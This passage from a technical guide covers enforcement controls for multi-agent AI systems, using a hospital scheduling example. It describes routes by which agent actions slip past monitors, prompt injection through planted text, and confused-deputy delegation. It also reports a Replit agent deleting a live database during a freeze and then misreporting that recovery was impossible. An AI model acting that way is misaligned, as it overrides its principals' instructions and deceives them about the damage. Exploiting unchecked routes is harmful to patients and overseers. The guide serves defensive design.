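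ActPlane attaches its rules to processes. A sub-agent's process inherits every rule of its parent and can add restrictions but not remove any. Inheritance works only within one machine, so an agent that the hospital contacts over A2A would not inherit the rules.

A check on the right route can still lack the information that a rule about delegation needs. Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, tested one policy at four places: a wrapper in the agent's code, an MCP gateway, a network proxy and a coding-agent hook. Of the 336 test cases about acting on someone else's behalf, the wrapper could evaluate all of them, the hook 14, and the gateway and the proxy eight each. The proxy is inherently limited because an ordinary web request does not record who delegated to whom. The gateway can read a record of the delegation if the sender includes one, but the tests never sent one.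 A monitor inside the agents' own software has access to more information. The one in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) applies rules directly to messages between agents, as well as to model calls and tool calls.

guardscope analyses one agent at a time, on the reasoning that a builder can put a control on each. This leaves out the routes that agents open for each other, as when the records agent's reply leads the coordinator to delegate to the messaging agent. The map for each agent should therefore include the routes of every agent that may act on its messages.

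### What the measurements show

guardscope is also a measuring tool. Toyoda and colleagues built each of the eight arrangements and ran the same 15 actions on it: seven tool calls and eight other actions, such as writing a file, starting a program or connecting directly to the network. (That there were 15 actions and 15 routes is a coincidence.) They replayed fixed instructions through a real harness, with no model involved, so every run was the same. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what took place. The framework compared this with the control's own records, and it accepted a refusal only if the sensor had no trace of the refused action.

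Before each run, the framework attempted one action that the policy had to refuse. It continued only after the control had refused the action and the refusal had appeared in the collected records. A control can start before it enforces anything, and without this readiness check Toyoda and colleagues would have counted its first misses as gaps in coverage.

With harness permissions and a gateway in place, the controls checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect without any check. ActPlane, which runs in the kernel, checked seven of those eight actions and stopped one of them by killing the program. It missed the eighth, a network message, and all seven tool calls. A kernel tool could in theory check 13 of the 15 routes, but ActPlane monitors only the kinds of event for which its developers wrote hooks. It also loaded on only one of the three kernel versions that the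 researchers tried. Together, the two runs cover 14 of the 15 actions. Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining checks at different layers in this way, but they did not test this combination.

The 15 actions used only four of the 15 routes: operations by the harness process itself, direct connections, tool calls over HTTP and tool calls to a child program. The table's entries for the other 11 routes, including delegation, are based only on analysis.

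A check can also reach the wrong decision. A gateway that approved every request would score the same as one with excellent rules. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) separates the two ideas as mediation, where a system observes and evaluates an action, and enforcement, where it blocks or changes the action.

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured decisions using 38 rules from real software projects, with five generated runs for each rule, of which three broke it and two did not. The paper's own tool, also called ActPlane, detected 77.2% of the violations, while three systems that judge tool calls detected between 34% and 40%. All four did about equally well when an agent broke a rule directly, but the three tool-call systems caught almost nothing when the forbidden action was hidden inside an innocent-looking program.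 guardscope may therefore overstate how well one route is checked. It counts the harness as checking any program the harness starts, but the harness may be able to inspect only the command that starts the program, which could be as uninformative as "run report.py".

ActPlane wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 permitted runs, nearly always because an AI-written rule was too broad. The agent complied far more often when ActPlane explained its refusals. A version that returned only the operating system's error message detected about as many violations, but the agent went on to comply in only 31.4% of those cases, compared with 97.7% with an explanation. ActPlane slowed the tested workloads by 1.9% to 8.4%.

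Shaw's tests add two ways a well-placed check can fail. First, the check may lack information it needs. If a rule restricts where a call may go and the gateway passes on no destination, the tested system treats the rule as not applicable and allows the call. Second, the system may allow calls by default when no decision is available. For a few unusual inputs, the hook never asked for a decision, so the tested system let the calls proceed. Shaw recommends refusing calls in such cases. Both findings come from a single system that Shaw built, but other systems can easily be checked for the same problems.

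Delay is little reason to avoid any of these placements. On Shaw's laptop, the median decision took 39.5 milliseconds in the wrapper and 91.8 in the MCP gateway, the slowest of the four. At the gateway's speed, checking all eight actions in the knee-scan request would add about 0.7 seconds. Zheng and colleagues assume that each model call takes between two and ten seconds, so the request's twelve calls would take at least 24 seconds.

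### Mapping the hospital's routes

The records agent is a good place to start because it handles the most sensitive data and needs to do very little. Suppose its lookup tool is a small MCP server that the harness starts on the same machine, and that the harness also included a tool for running shell commands by default and nobody removed it.

The builder lists the routes by trying each of the 15 on the real installation, since the documentation may not mention what a default setting allows. The shell tool alone opens five, because it can start programs, leave them running, schedule jobs, connect to the network and contact other programs on the machine. A diagnosis could leave the hospital through any of these.

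**Removing a route the agent does not need is better than checking it**, because a check depends on a policy that someone could write badly. The hospital deletes the shell tool and has the operating system refuse to start any program except the lookup server, in case a faulty tool tries to start one. The network needs similar restrictions. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) demonstrates a kernel rule that refuses every connection from a tool's process except those to one approved gate.

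**The remaining routes need checks.** The lookup passes through the harness, which has the patient number and the session, so the hospital compares them there. The database should accept the lookup server's credential and no other from this machine. The agent's answer to the coordinator is easier to miss because the model writes it as plain text and the harness forwards it without a tool call. A check that runs only on tool calls will not examine it. The hospital needs a separate check on returned text, since a sentence planted in a referral letter would reach the coordinator this way.

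Each time the system starts, it tests the checks by requesting a fictitious patient's record that the policy forbids it to open. It accepts real patients only after the refusal appears in the log. The hospital should also disconnect the policy service once and verify that lookups stop.

**Record what stays unchecked.** The result for the records agent might look like this:

| Route | Decision | What stays unchecked |
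|---|---|---|
| Record lookup through the local tool server | Harness compares patient and session; database accepts one credential | Whether the answer contains more than the task needs |
| Text returned to the coordinator | Separate check in the harness | Meaning that the check fails to recognise |
| Connection to the model's provider | Network rule allows this address | The content of the prompts |
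| Small functions inside the harness, such as date calculations | Harness permissions; operating system limits files and connections | Errors within those limits |
| Shell commands, background programs, scheduled jobs | Removed and blocked | Flaws in the operating system |
| Other tool servers, network connections and local helper programs | Removed and blocked | A later configuration change |
| MCP resource reads and requests from the tool server | Turned off in the harness | An update that turns them on again |

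Each of the other agents needs its own map. If the messaging agent uses a code library that connects directly to the phone company, its texts bypass both the harness's permissions and the gateway. The hospital can make sending a text a tool call that passes through the gateway, and store the key for the phone company's service there. The other agents then can't bypass the gateway to send texts, even if one of them finds an open connection.

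The coordinator has few routes of its own but can reach those of all three workers, so its map is the longest. The next stage of the work covers the policies and credentials for those routes. The last column of the insurance agent's map contains everything that happens after the message leaves the hospital.

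## Giving each agent limited authority and enforcing rules on its actions

A check on the right route still needs reliable facts about who is acting and for whom, and a rule to apply to those facts. The facts come from credentials, so the hospital has to set up its credentials first.

### One identity for each agent

If the four agents share a database password, they all have the same access to the database. The hospital also can't tell from the database's log which agent opened a record, or lock out one agent without locking out the rest.

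An agent's identity is a name that other software can verify, usually because the agent's harness holds a secret key and signs requests with it. The key belongs in the harness because a model that could read it might repeat it in a message. Foundry, Microsoft's hosting service for agents, gives each agent its own identity in Entra, Microsoft's directory system. This identity establishes which agent is calling, but Microsoft notes that customers must still decide what the agent may do in their own applications.

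A hospital may run fifty copies of the records agent at once. If they all share one long-lived key, the hospital can't cut off a copy that has read a referral letter containing malicious instructions without stopping the other forty-nine. Giving each run its own credential lets the hospital stop that copy alone, and if the credential expires within minutes, a stolen one soon stops working.

### How authority shrinks along a chain

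The records agent must be able to open any patient's file, because any patient may write in. Suppose patient 4711 asks to move her scan, and the coordinator's model puts 4712 in the delegation, either by mistake or because of planted text. The records agent requests file 4712. Its credential is genuine and covers every file, so the database verifies it and returns the record, making the agent a confused deputy.

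To prevent this, the hospital has to work out the permission for the chain as a whole. Write *D*(*x*) for everything that a person or agent *x* may cause to happen, directly or by asking another agent, and *A*(*x*) for what *x* may do itself. When patient *p* makes a request through coordinator *c* to records agent *r*, the effective permission is

*D*(*p*) ∩ *D*(*c*) ∩ *A*(*r*).

The patient may authorize the use of her own file, the coordinator may ask what any patient's booking requires, and the records agent may read any file. The only action all three permissions allow is looking up the booking requirements in the patient's file, number 4711. The chain's authority is the intersection of these permissions, which is never larger than any one of them, so adding agents to the chain can't add authority.

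When the hospital intersects permissions, it has to distinguish what each party may do directly from what it may ask another agent to do. The coordinator may not open medical records itself, so if the hospital intersected only direct permissions, no lookup would be possible and the records agent would have no purpose. A builder who runs into this may be tempted to give the coordinator access to the files, which would remove the protection that dividing the work was supposed to provide.

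### Exchanging tokens

OAuth, the usual standard for giving software limited access, offers a way to put this into practice. A token is a credential that states what its holder may do, and for how long. Under OAuth's token exchange standard, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2020, a program can trade one token for another. In the hospital it could work like this:

1. The patient logs in. The hospital's authorization server, the program that issues tokens, creates one that names her as the subject and is valid only at the coordinator.
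2. To delegate, the coordinator's harness sends the server this token and its own credential. The server checks what the coordinator may ask for and returns a token that is valid only at the records agent. It still names patient 4711 as the subject, names the coordinator as the party acting for her, covers booking requirements only, and expires in five minutes.
3. The records agent's harness trades that token for one that only the lookup server accepts.
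4. The lookup server compares the patient number in the call with the subject of the token. If the model wrote 4712, the server refuses.

No model handles a token at any step, so planted text can't change the subject.

The standard makes this possible but doesn't guarantee it. The authorization server's own policy determines how much the new token covers, and a carelessly written policy can produce a token as broad as the original. A token can also list the earlier agents in the chain, but under the standard, the current agent is the only agent recipients may consider when deciding on access. The server therefore has to apply the intersection when it issues the token. Tokens also don't prevent mistakes that fall within the patient's own authority, such as the coordinator misreading her message and canceling her scan.

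### What MCP and A2A provide

The July 2026 version of MCP covers one link of such a chain. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires a client to name the server it wants a token for, and requires that server to reject tokens issued for any other. The server also must not pass on a token it has received. If the hospital puts an MCP server in front of its billing system, that server needs a separate credential for billing.

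However, authorization is still optional in MCP, and the rules cover only connections over HTTP. A server that the harness starts on the same machine, such as the hospital's lookup server, should instead take its credentials from its environment, the settings a program receives when it starts. A credential set at startup is the same for every patient, so the hospital must either supply each patient's token another way or run the lookup server over HTTP.

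Another part of the specification can expand an agent's authority during a run. When a token doesn't cover an operation, the server can reply with the scopes (named permissions) that the operation requires. The client should then request a new token covering both those scopes and the ones it requested before. This lets the agent keep access it still needs, but an agent that works all day may end up with every permission it has needed since morning. The hospital can limit this by starting each patient's request with a new, narrow token and checking any request for more scopes against its policy.

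Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six authorization changes in that version of MCP and considers none of them a new concept. They mostly make explicit which authorization server a client is dealing with. For instance, a client may not reuse one authorization server's credentials with another.

Organisations can also manage access centrally. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes an extension that lets an IT department set access policies, so employees no longer approve each server themselves. According to AI Beat (2026), the extension became stable on 18 June. When a user logs in, the client obtains a signed statement of the user's identity and exchanges it for an access token without showing a consent screen. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* explains that Claude supports the extension and that users inherit access from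 their existing groups. gentic.news reports that the IETF's OAuth group adopted the underlying exchange for standards work in September 2025.

However, groups and roles describe employees, whose access is usually far wider than any one task requires. If a nurse's agent inherits all of the nurse's access, an attacker who plants an instruction can use the agent to reach everything the nurse may open. Patients aren't in the staff directory, so the hospital would need the token exchange described above anyway.

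A2A requires servers to check authorization on every operation. According to AGNTCY, a server must verify access before it looks up a task, so that its reply can't reveal whether the task exists. Another hospital's agent should therefore be unable to read or cancel this hospital's coverage question. Agentic Portal's *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* reports that version 1.0 also added signature verification for agent cards and support for mutual TLS, in which both sides prove their identity when they connect.

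A valid signature shows who published a card, but the agent behind it may still be careless or dishonest. Identra's *What is the A2A protocol?* also warns against assuming that A2A passes on a user's permissions. The insurer can verify that the hospital's insurance agent is calling, but the two organisations must arrange their own way to prove that patient 4711 agreed to the question.

### An instruction and an enforced rule

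In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to change nothing during a code freeze, but it deleted the live database, including records on more than 1,200 executives. It also told him, wrongly, that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the platform would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

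The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, and the agent could still write to the live database. An enforced freeze would have removed the agent's write permission until a person restored it, so the deletion would have failed however the model interpreted the instruction.

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the same weakness in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*. They put a shop's policies in the system prompt of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model at the time, including one that allowed refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. When a simulated customer insisted on a PayPal refund for a credit card purchase, the model tried to process it. Across 17 such hostile requests, the model broke the shop's policies in 13 and completed the forbidden goal in five.

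Rules in a prompt can also stop an agent from doing permitted work. *GuardAgent* (2024) describes a test of an agent that answers questions from hospital records, where doctors, nurses and administrators may each use different databases. With the access rules in its prompt, the GPT-4 agent let through about 9% of the forbidden requests and correctly answered only 3.2% of the permitted ones. Today's models would do much better on both measures, but a prompt still can't guarantee compliance, and Lemkin needed the agent to obey the freeze every time.

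### How a policy engine decides

A policy engine is a program that applies written rules to proposed actions. It receives an intercepted action, collects facts about the agent and the context, and finds the rules that apply. It then returns a verdict to allow the action, refuse it, or hold it until a person decides.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) uses rules made up of a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In the paper's example, the trigger is a money transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the verified family, and the enforcement is to ask the user. A rule can also replace an action with a safer one or have the model examine its own plan. Self-examination is the weakest option because it leaves the decision to the model that the rule was meant to constrain.

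Whoever writes a policy must also choose what happens when no rule applies. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) blocks every tool call that no rule allows. In Sistla and colleagues' tests of Tether, the main policy allows whatever no rule forbids. If the writer forgets a rule, the first default will interrupt legitimate work and the second will allow harmful actions. Refusing by default suits the hospital's agents, since each has only a few things to do. For a coding agent that runs hundreds of different commands, the allowed commands are much harder to list in advance.

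In plain language, one rule for the hospital's calendar is that only the coordinator may cancel or move an appointment, and only for the patient who is asking. If the appointment is urgent, a staff member must have confirmed that exact change within the last 15 minutes, and each confirmation can be used only once.

```
before calendar.change(appointment, action, new_time):
    agent   = acting agent named in the token
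    patient = subject named in the token
    appt    = calendar's own record of the appointment

    if any of these is missing:     refuse
    if agent is not coordinator:    refuse
    if appt.patient is not patient: refuse

    if appt.urgent:
        c = unused staff confirmation of this appointment,
            action and new_time, at most 15 minutes old
        if there is no c:           hold the call and ask staff
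        mark c as used

    allow
```

In the first trace, patient 4711 asks to cancel her urgent scan, S88.

| Time | Event | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | The coordinator calls for S88 to be cancelled | Hold and ask staff: the scan is urgent and nobody has confirmed |
| 10:09 | A nurse phones the patient and confirms the cancellation in the staff system | None; the engine stores the confirmation |
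| 10:09 | The harness submits the same call again | Allow; the confirmation is now used |

In the second trace, the same patient asks to cancel an ordinary follow-up visit, S90, and the coordinator's model writes S91.

| Time | Event | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 10:15 | The coordinator calls for S91 to be cancelled | Refuse: the calendar shows that S91 belongs to patient 4712 |
| 10:15 | The coordinator reads the reason and calls for S90 to be cancelled | Allow: right patient, not urgent |

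The engine checks the calendar's own record to determine whether a scan is urgent. If it relied on the coordinator's model instead, the model could mistakenly mark an urgent scan as routine, and the staff would never be told. The rule covers moves as well as cancellations, because an agent that is not allowed to cancel an urgent scan could otherwise postpone it to next year.

### Rules on single calls

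AgentSpec and Progent check each call's name, argument values and current circumstances. To test AgentSpec, Wang and colleagues wrote rules for a coding agent given 750 risky instructions, a simulated household robot, and a self-driving car in eight scenarios where it would otherwise break traffic law or get stuck. The rules caught over 90% of the risky programs and stopped every hazardous robot task, and the car passed all eight scenarios, but the robot's success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking a rule's conditions took one to three milliseconds.

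These figures show that the language can express the necessary rules. They are weaker evidence that an author would think of those rules, because the researchers wrote them from the test set's own descriptions of the risks. When a language model wrote the robot's rules from a few examples, they caught only 71% of the unsafe cases. One rule banned all pouring, which also stopped the robot from watering a houseplant.

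Progent uses a language model to draft a policy from the user's task and revise it as the agent gathers more information. After each revision, a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether the new policy permits anything the old one did not. If it does, the revision needs approval; otherwise, it takes effect at once. For example, if the agent finds that a summary should go to a user named Alice, the model can revise the policy to allow messages only to Alice, and this change needs no approval.

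Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two collections of tasks with planted instructions, AgentDojo and ASB. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of the attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. The rules also helped Claude Sonnet 4, a model with stronger training against such attacks, reducing its attack success rate on AgentDojo from 6.8% to 0.5%.

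Progent also blocked over 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against a system with a coordinator and six workers. In that test, one policy covered the whole system, which made sense because all the agents worked for the same user. The hospital would need a policy for each agent, because a shared policy would let the messaging agent do anything the records agent is allowed to do.

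*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that planted text in a tool's result may lead the model to loosen the policy. The approval step prevents this only if the approver pays attention. Progent also can't stop an attack that changes only what an agent writes, such as one that puts a false statement in the records agent's reply.

### Rules on order and history

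Some rules, like the bank's dual-control rule, depend on earlier steps. For example, looking up an order before the customer has logged in would leak information. Kamath and colleagues built Agent-C to express such conditions. One of its rules permits an order lookup only if an earlier call successfully identified the customer and the order belongs to that customer. Agent-C records each call and uses a solver to check whether the next one would break a rule. If it would, Agent-C makes the model generate a different call.

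Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 165 customer service tasks for a shop and an airline, plus 34 hostile ones. Agents with Agent-C never broke a rule. With the open model Qwen3-32B, unprotected agents followed the rules in only 38% of the ordinary shop tasks, and agents with AgentSpec in 84%. Kamath and colleagues had already proved that Agent-C's method never permits a call that breaks its written rules, so the test can show only that the software matches the proof, not that the rules capture everything the shop wanted.

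Strict enforcement didn't make the agents less useful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 80.5% of the shop tasks with Agent-C and 76.5% without it, probably because it could correct itself after a call was refused. But tasks took longer. With Qwen3-32B, ordinary tasks took an average of 480 seconds with Agent-C, compared with 409 with AgentSpec and 333 for unprotected agents.

Tether tracks labels on files as well as past events. It can allow an agent to upload a report and later refuse the identical command because the agent has since copied confidential data into the report. Tether wrongly stopped 74 legitimate runs in testing. In 50 of them, the agent had tried to change protected files without being asked to, which an operator might well want to know about. Another 17 involved broad searches that happened to open secret files.

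Sistla and colleagues refined the policy by testing it on benchmark runs, so its error rates would probably be higher on unfamiliar work. They acknowledge that the tracing slowed their experiments but do not say by how much. Such rules could not cover between a fifth and a quarter of the runs in one collection, and 28% in the other, because judging those runs required understanding the content.

### Models as judges

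A model can read that content. GuardAgent gives a judging model the access rules and the agent's proposed action, and the judge writes a short program to compare them. On the hospital records test, with GPT-4, it refused 97.5% of the forbidden requests and none of the permitted ones. A judge that decided without writing a program made errors such as adding a forbidden database to a nurse's list because the question required it. This is good evidence for having the judge write a program, but weaker evidence for using a judge here at all, because the rules were a fixed list of roles and databases, which a database's own permissions could enforce exactly.

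*ShieldAgent* (2025) covers less clear-cut rules, drawn from policies for websites such as shops and code repositories. The judge breaks each policy into conditions, gathers evidence on each, and combines the results. On recorded runs of a web agent under two kinds of attack, its verdicts were correct in 90.4% and 91.7% of cases, compared with 81.4% and 84.8% for GuardAgent.

Sistla and colleagues provide the most useful comparison because they ran a judge and fixed rules on the same attacks. The judge was Auto Mode, a Claude Code feature in which a model reviews proposed actions. It caught 91.6% of the attacks and wrongly stopped 9.7% of the legitimate runs. When they gave it Tether's policy as text, it wrongly stopped only 3.5% of legitimate runs, fewer than Tether did, but caught only 89.2% of the attacks. The test favours Tether because it included only attacks that Tether can trace.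 Still, the judge was given the correct rules and applied them inconsistently.

| System | Basis of the verdict | Violations | Legitimate work | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | One call, hand-written rules | Over 90% of risky programs caught | Safe robot tasks completed: 58.6% to 54.3% | 1–3 ms per check |
| Progent | One call, model-drafted rules | Successful attacks: 39.9% to 1.0%, and 70.3% to 3.9% | About unchanged | A rule check, plus model calls to revise the policy |
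| Agent-C | Order of calls and stored data | None in any test | Task success rose in most tests | Ordinary tasks 44% longer |
| Tether | Labels that change with each action | All 344 attacks in scope blocked | 4.7% of runs wrongly stopped | Slower, no figure |
| GuardAgent | Model writes a checking program | 97.5% of forbidden requests refused | No permitted request refused | About 60 s per sample, measured on ShieldAgent's benchmark |
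| ShieldAgent | Model gathers evidence on each condition | About 91% of verdicts correct | 4.0–5.6% wrongly flagged | 31–34 s per sample |

The tests differ too much to rank the systems from the table, but the delays differ by a factor of thousands, and faster models won't close that gap soon. A hospital can check every call against fixed rules but should use a judge sparingly. It can also let the judge change "allow" to "ask a person" but never overrule a refusal, so that an attacker who fools the judge gains nothing beyond what the fixed rules already permit.

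### Microsoft's toolkit

Few builders will write a policy engine from scratch. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* describes an open-source set of seven packages, several of which limit agents' authority or enforce rules on their actions. One is a policy engine that intercepts each action before it runs. Another gives agents cryptographic identities and a trust score from 0 to 1,000 that changes with their behaviour. The toolkit also includes approval workflows that can require several people to agree.

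Builders can write the rules in YAML, a simple text format, or in the established policy languages Rego and Cedar. Sistla and colleagues note that Cedar evaluates each action separately. Amazon's Dogwood, released in August 2026, extends Cedar with conditions on earlier tool calls.

The toolkit connects to agent frameworks through their existing hooks. This makes it easy to install, but actions that bypass those hooks also bypass the toolkit. Microsoft lists working integrations with several frameworks, including a plugin in the marketplace of the agent platform Dify. These integrations don't show how many violations the toolkit has stopped, and the announcement gives no prevention rate.

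Microsoft states that the engine decides within 0.1 milliseconds in 99% of cases. This is plausible for evaluating a rule, but in Shaw's tests of a different system, the whole trip from agent to decision and back took hundreds of times as long. The engine is also stateless (it keeps no memory between decisions), so to apply the calendar rule above, the hospital would have to store staff confirmations elsewhere and supply them with each request.

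The toolkit's claim to address ten major risks with "deterministic" enforcement needs qualifying, because its defense against hijacked goals relies on a classifier that estimates an agent's intent. Even if a rule acts on that estimate predictably, the estimate can be wrong. Trust scores can also be misleading, because an agent can earn a high score over a thousand harmless requests and then read a letter containing malicious instructions. The hospital therefore shouldn't let a high score give an agent permissions that its role doesn't require.

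### Asking a person

Requiring human approval is another possible verdict, but it takes a person's time. It should be reserved for actions that merit it and are rare enough for a person to think about each case, such as cancelling an urgent scan. Opening the file of the patient who is asking does not need approval, because the token already determines whether the agent may do it, and a nurse who had to approve hundreds of lookups a day would only add delay.

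When a person reviewed Progent's first policy and every proposed expansion, no AgentDojo attack succeeded. Only 6% of the policy revisions needed a decision, because the solver handled the rest. Shi and colleagues also simulated the worst possible approver, one who accepts everything, which produced the 1.0% attack success rate in the table. Attentive review therefore lowered the rate by only one percentage point on those tasks, because the model drafting the policy had seldom proposed anything dangerous. The reviewer could matter far more if an attacker targeted that model.

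There is less direct evidence on approval fatigue, the tendency to click "yes" after too many requests. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission prompts. Fatigue could explain that rate, or most of the requests may have been appropriate to approve. In the AgentSpec coding test, the researchers themselves reviewed 333 flagged programs and let 58 run because they judged them harmless.

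A stronger reason to expect fatigue is that when attacks are rare, most flagged runs will be legitimate. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 runs contain an attack, and that a control as accurate as Tether sends every run it would have blocked to a person. It will flag all 10 attacks and about 470 legitimate runs. A reviewer who approves everything without reading will be right 98% of the time, and will learn that reading is a waste of effort. Sistla and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which security engineers know from intrusion alarms. The remedy is to ask for approval less often, by writing narrower rules and automatically refusing actions that nobody would approve.

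The approver also needs information that the agent did not write. If planted text has misled the coordinator, its summary will make the cancellation sound reasonable, so the hospital's approval screen should show the patient's original message and the calendar's record of the scan. The confirmation must also come from outside the agent. In the Agent-C tests, the agent recorded a customer's consent by calling one of its own tools, so it could have mistakenly recorded consent that nobody gave. The nurse in the first trace confirms through the staff system, using a login that no agent has.

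If nobody answers, the hospital should treat the held call as refused when it expires, keep the scan in the calendar, and tell the patient that her request is still waiting for a person.

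## Limiting spending, steps and time

A policy engine that judges calls one at a time can approve every call in a run that never ends, such as one stuck on an unanswered insurance question. A budget ends the run without anyone having to decide which call was one too many. (Some budgets count tokens, which here are the short pieces of text by which providers measure and bill a model's work, not the credentials of the same name.)

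### Recorded overruns

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 confirmed budget overruns in 21 agent projects between 2023 and 2026. "Confirmed" means that a user publicly described a reproducible overrun, not that anyone checked the user's bill. Khan began with popular open-source projects on GitHub and kept those that either offered a spending limit or had a report of runaway costs. A search of their fault reports for words such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop" eventually produced 110 entries: the 63 overruns, 28 cases where a project's own developers acknowledged a missing or broken limit, 14 requests for a limit, and five borderline cases.

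| Mechanism | Entries | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | An agent repeats a failing step and pays each time |
| Hidden costs | 22 | The software reports spending wrongly or not at all |
| Growing context | 13 | Each call carries more text than the one before |
| Missing budgets | 12 | The framework has no working limit on total spending |
| Delegation fan-out | 11 | Several sub-agents spend from one allowance at once |
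| Others | 25 | Storage that multiplies costs (13), settings that the software silently drops (6), images and other media (6) |

These counts cover all 110 entries, not just the 63 overruns. Two people independently classified the entries. They agreed well on each entry's type (a kappa of 0.84) but only moderately on its mechanism (0.44), because many cases have several causes. For example, when a framework ignores the setting that turns off retries, the case is both a dropped setting and a retry loop. The counts are therefore weak evidence that retry loops outnumber hidden costs.

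The catalogue shows that similar overruns recur in software from different teams. It can't show how often they happen, because Khan chose projects partly because they had overruns to report, and nobody counted the runs that stayed within budget. As a partial check, Khan read 186 fault reports from a separate sample of 20 popular projects, chosen without cost-related keywords, and found likely cases in 12 of the projects. Only one person classified those reports, and a single likely case was enough for a project to count towards the 12.

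Most of the recorded losses are small. The largest is about $2,150, and one user of Claude Code lost $235 in four days. Khan remarks that nothing prevented any of the overruns before the user had paid, but a catalogue of overruns would hardly include ones that were prevented.

### The $47,000 loop and better-documented cases

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) opens with the story of a much larger bill, for $47,000, which arrived after two of four research agents had been asking each other for clarification for eleven days. Its source is a November 2025 article by Kusireddy on the news site Tech Startups. Anhaia's *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* traces the story further back, to a post on the blogging site Medium. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) attributes it to GetOnStack, a company that was promoting its own platform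 for preventing such failures.

The retellings give weekly costs of $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, which add up to $25,658, and they don't explain the other $21,342 of the $47,000 bill. The story has also gained detail as it was retold. According to Anhaia, the Medium post mentions only "four LangChain agents", while the Tech Startups article gives each one a role. Two agents could certainly get stuck like this, but no independent confirmation of the bill has turned up, and the company that reported it was selling a remedy.

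A loss of similar size has a better source. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) draws on the Google security consultancy's field work, and Churchill (2026) retells one of its cases in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. An unnamed financial company was using an agent to reconcile entries in its accounts when the agent encountered a corrupted empty value. The tool for formatting the record failed, and the agent kept trying to fix it. With no attacker involved, the agent made over 15,000 calls in under an hour and ran up about $50,000 in charges.

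The run made at least 250 calls a minute, at roughly $3.30 each. A $100 limit would have ended it after about 30 calls, or about seven seconds. With an alert but no limit, the run would have cost more than $8,000 if an engineer had taken ten minutes to stop it.

In a third case, reported by Cross (2026) in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, an agent with access to an Amazon cloud account rented five large servers for a job that a $10-a-month server could have done. The servers cost $6,531 in 24 hours, although Amazon later reduced the bill to $1,894. A token limit would have missed this spending because the agent spent the money through a tool, so a budget has to count tool costs as well as model costs.

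### How work multiplies

Agents that can start other agents make costs grow quickly. Suppose every agent may start four sub-agents, over three levels of delegation. The root agent starts 4, those start 16, and those start 64, so the run has

1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 agents.

Allowing two levels of sub-agents instead of three would reduce the total to 21 agents. Keeping three levels but allowing each agent three sub-agents instead of four would reduce it only to 40. Depth is usually the better limit to tighten first, because the last level contains most of the agents.

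Retries multiply when several layers of software each retry on their own. In the hospital, the code library that contacts the insurer might try three times before reporting a failure. The insurance agent might call the tool three times, and the coordinator might delegate the question three times. An insurer that never responded would receive 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests about one scan. Each layer's setting looks modest to the person who chose it. The hospital should let only one layer retry and have the others report the failure. The library is preferable because it can repeat a request without calling a model.

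Context makes long runs expensive even with a single agent. Most model services don't store the history between calls, so the harness resends all of it each time. Managed Code, a software company, gives the example of a run with 20 steps that each add 1,000 tokens. The provider bills 1,000 tokens of input for the first step, 2,000 for the second and so on up to 20,000 for the last, a total of 210,000. If the run stopped after ten steps, the total would be 55,000, about a quarter as much. Some providers charge less for text they have recently processed (a tenth of the usual price at Anthropic, according to Khan), but the cost still grows faster than the number of steps.

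### Which limits to set, and how high

No one limit covers all of this. The hospital's values below are invented, and apply to one patient's request unless the table states otherwise.

| Limit | What it bounds | What it misses | Hospital's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Text that models read and write | Money spent through tools | 200,000 |
| Money | Model calls and paid tools | Charges that appear only on a later bill | $1.00 |
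| Iterations | Turns of one agent's loop | The size of each turn | 15 for the coordinator, 5 for each worker |
| Delegation depth | Levels of agents below the coordinator | Many agents on one level | 1 |
| Fan-out | Delegations by one agent | Long runs inside each delegation | 6 |
| Concurrency | Work going on at the same time | Work done one piece after another | 3 workers per request; 10 open questions to the insurer across all patients |
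| Timeout | The wait for one call | Repeated calls, each with a new timer | 30 seconds per model call |
| Deadline | The whole request, including retries | Spending within the time allowed | 3 minutes |

The builder should take these values from measured runs. The knee-scan request needed six model calls from the coordinator and two from each worker, so limits of 15 and 5 leave room for a corrected mistake or a second attempt. A limit of six would stop the coordinator the first time a calendar slot was taken. If some kinds of request regularly need more, the hospital can give them their own limits instead of raising the limits for all requests. A delegation depth of 1 requires no measurement because no worker needs to delegate.

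Spending limits depend on what the result is worth. Anhaia suggests $0.50 for a customer support conversation, $5 for a research run that a user has approved and $20 for an item in a background job. A limit per request doesn't restrict the number of requests. At $1.00 each, 500 requests a day could cost the hospital $500, and a fault that starts requests by itself could cost any amount, so the hospital needs a daily limit too. It can set this in its account with the model provider, where no mistake in its own software can bypass it. The daily limit is a poor substitute for the others because it can't distinguish between agents, and reaching it stops every patient's request.

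Most frameworks make it easiest to limit iterations. Ye and Tan compared eight frameworks and found that all had iteration limits, timeouts and at least partial token limits, but none had a mechanism for dividing a cost budget among agents that delegate.

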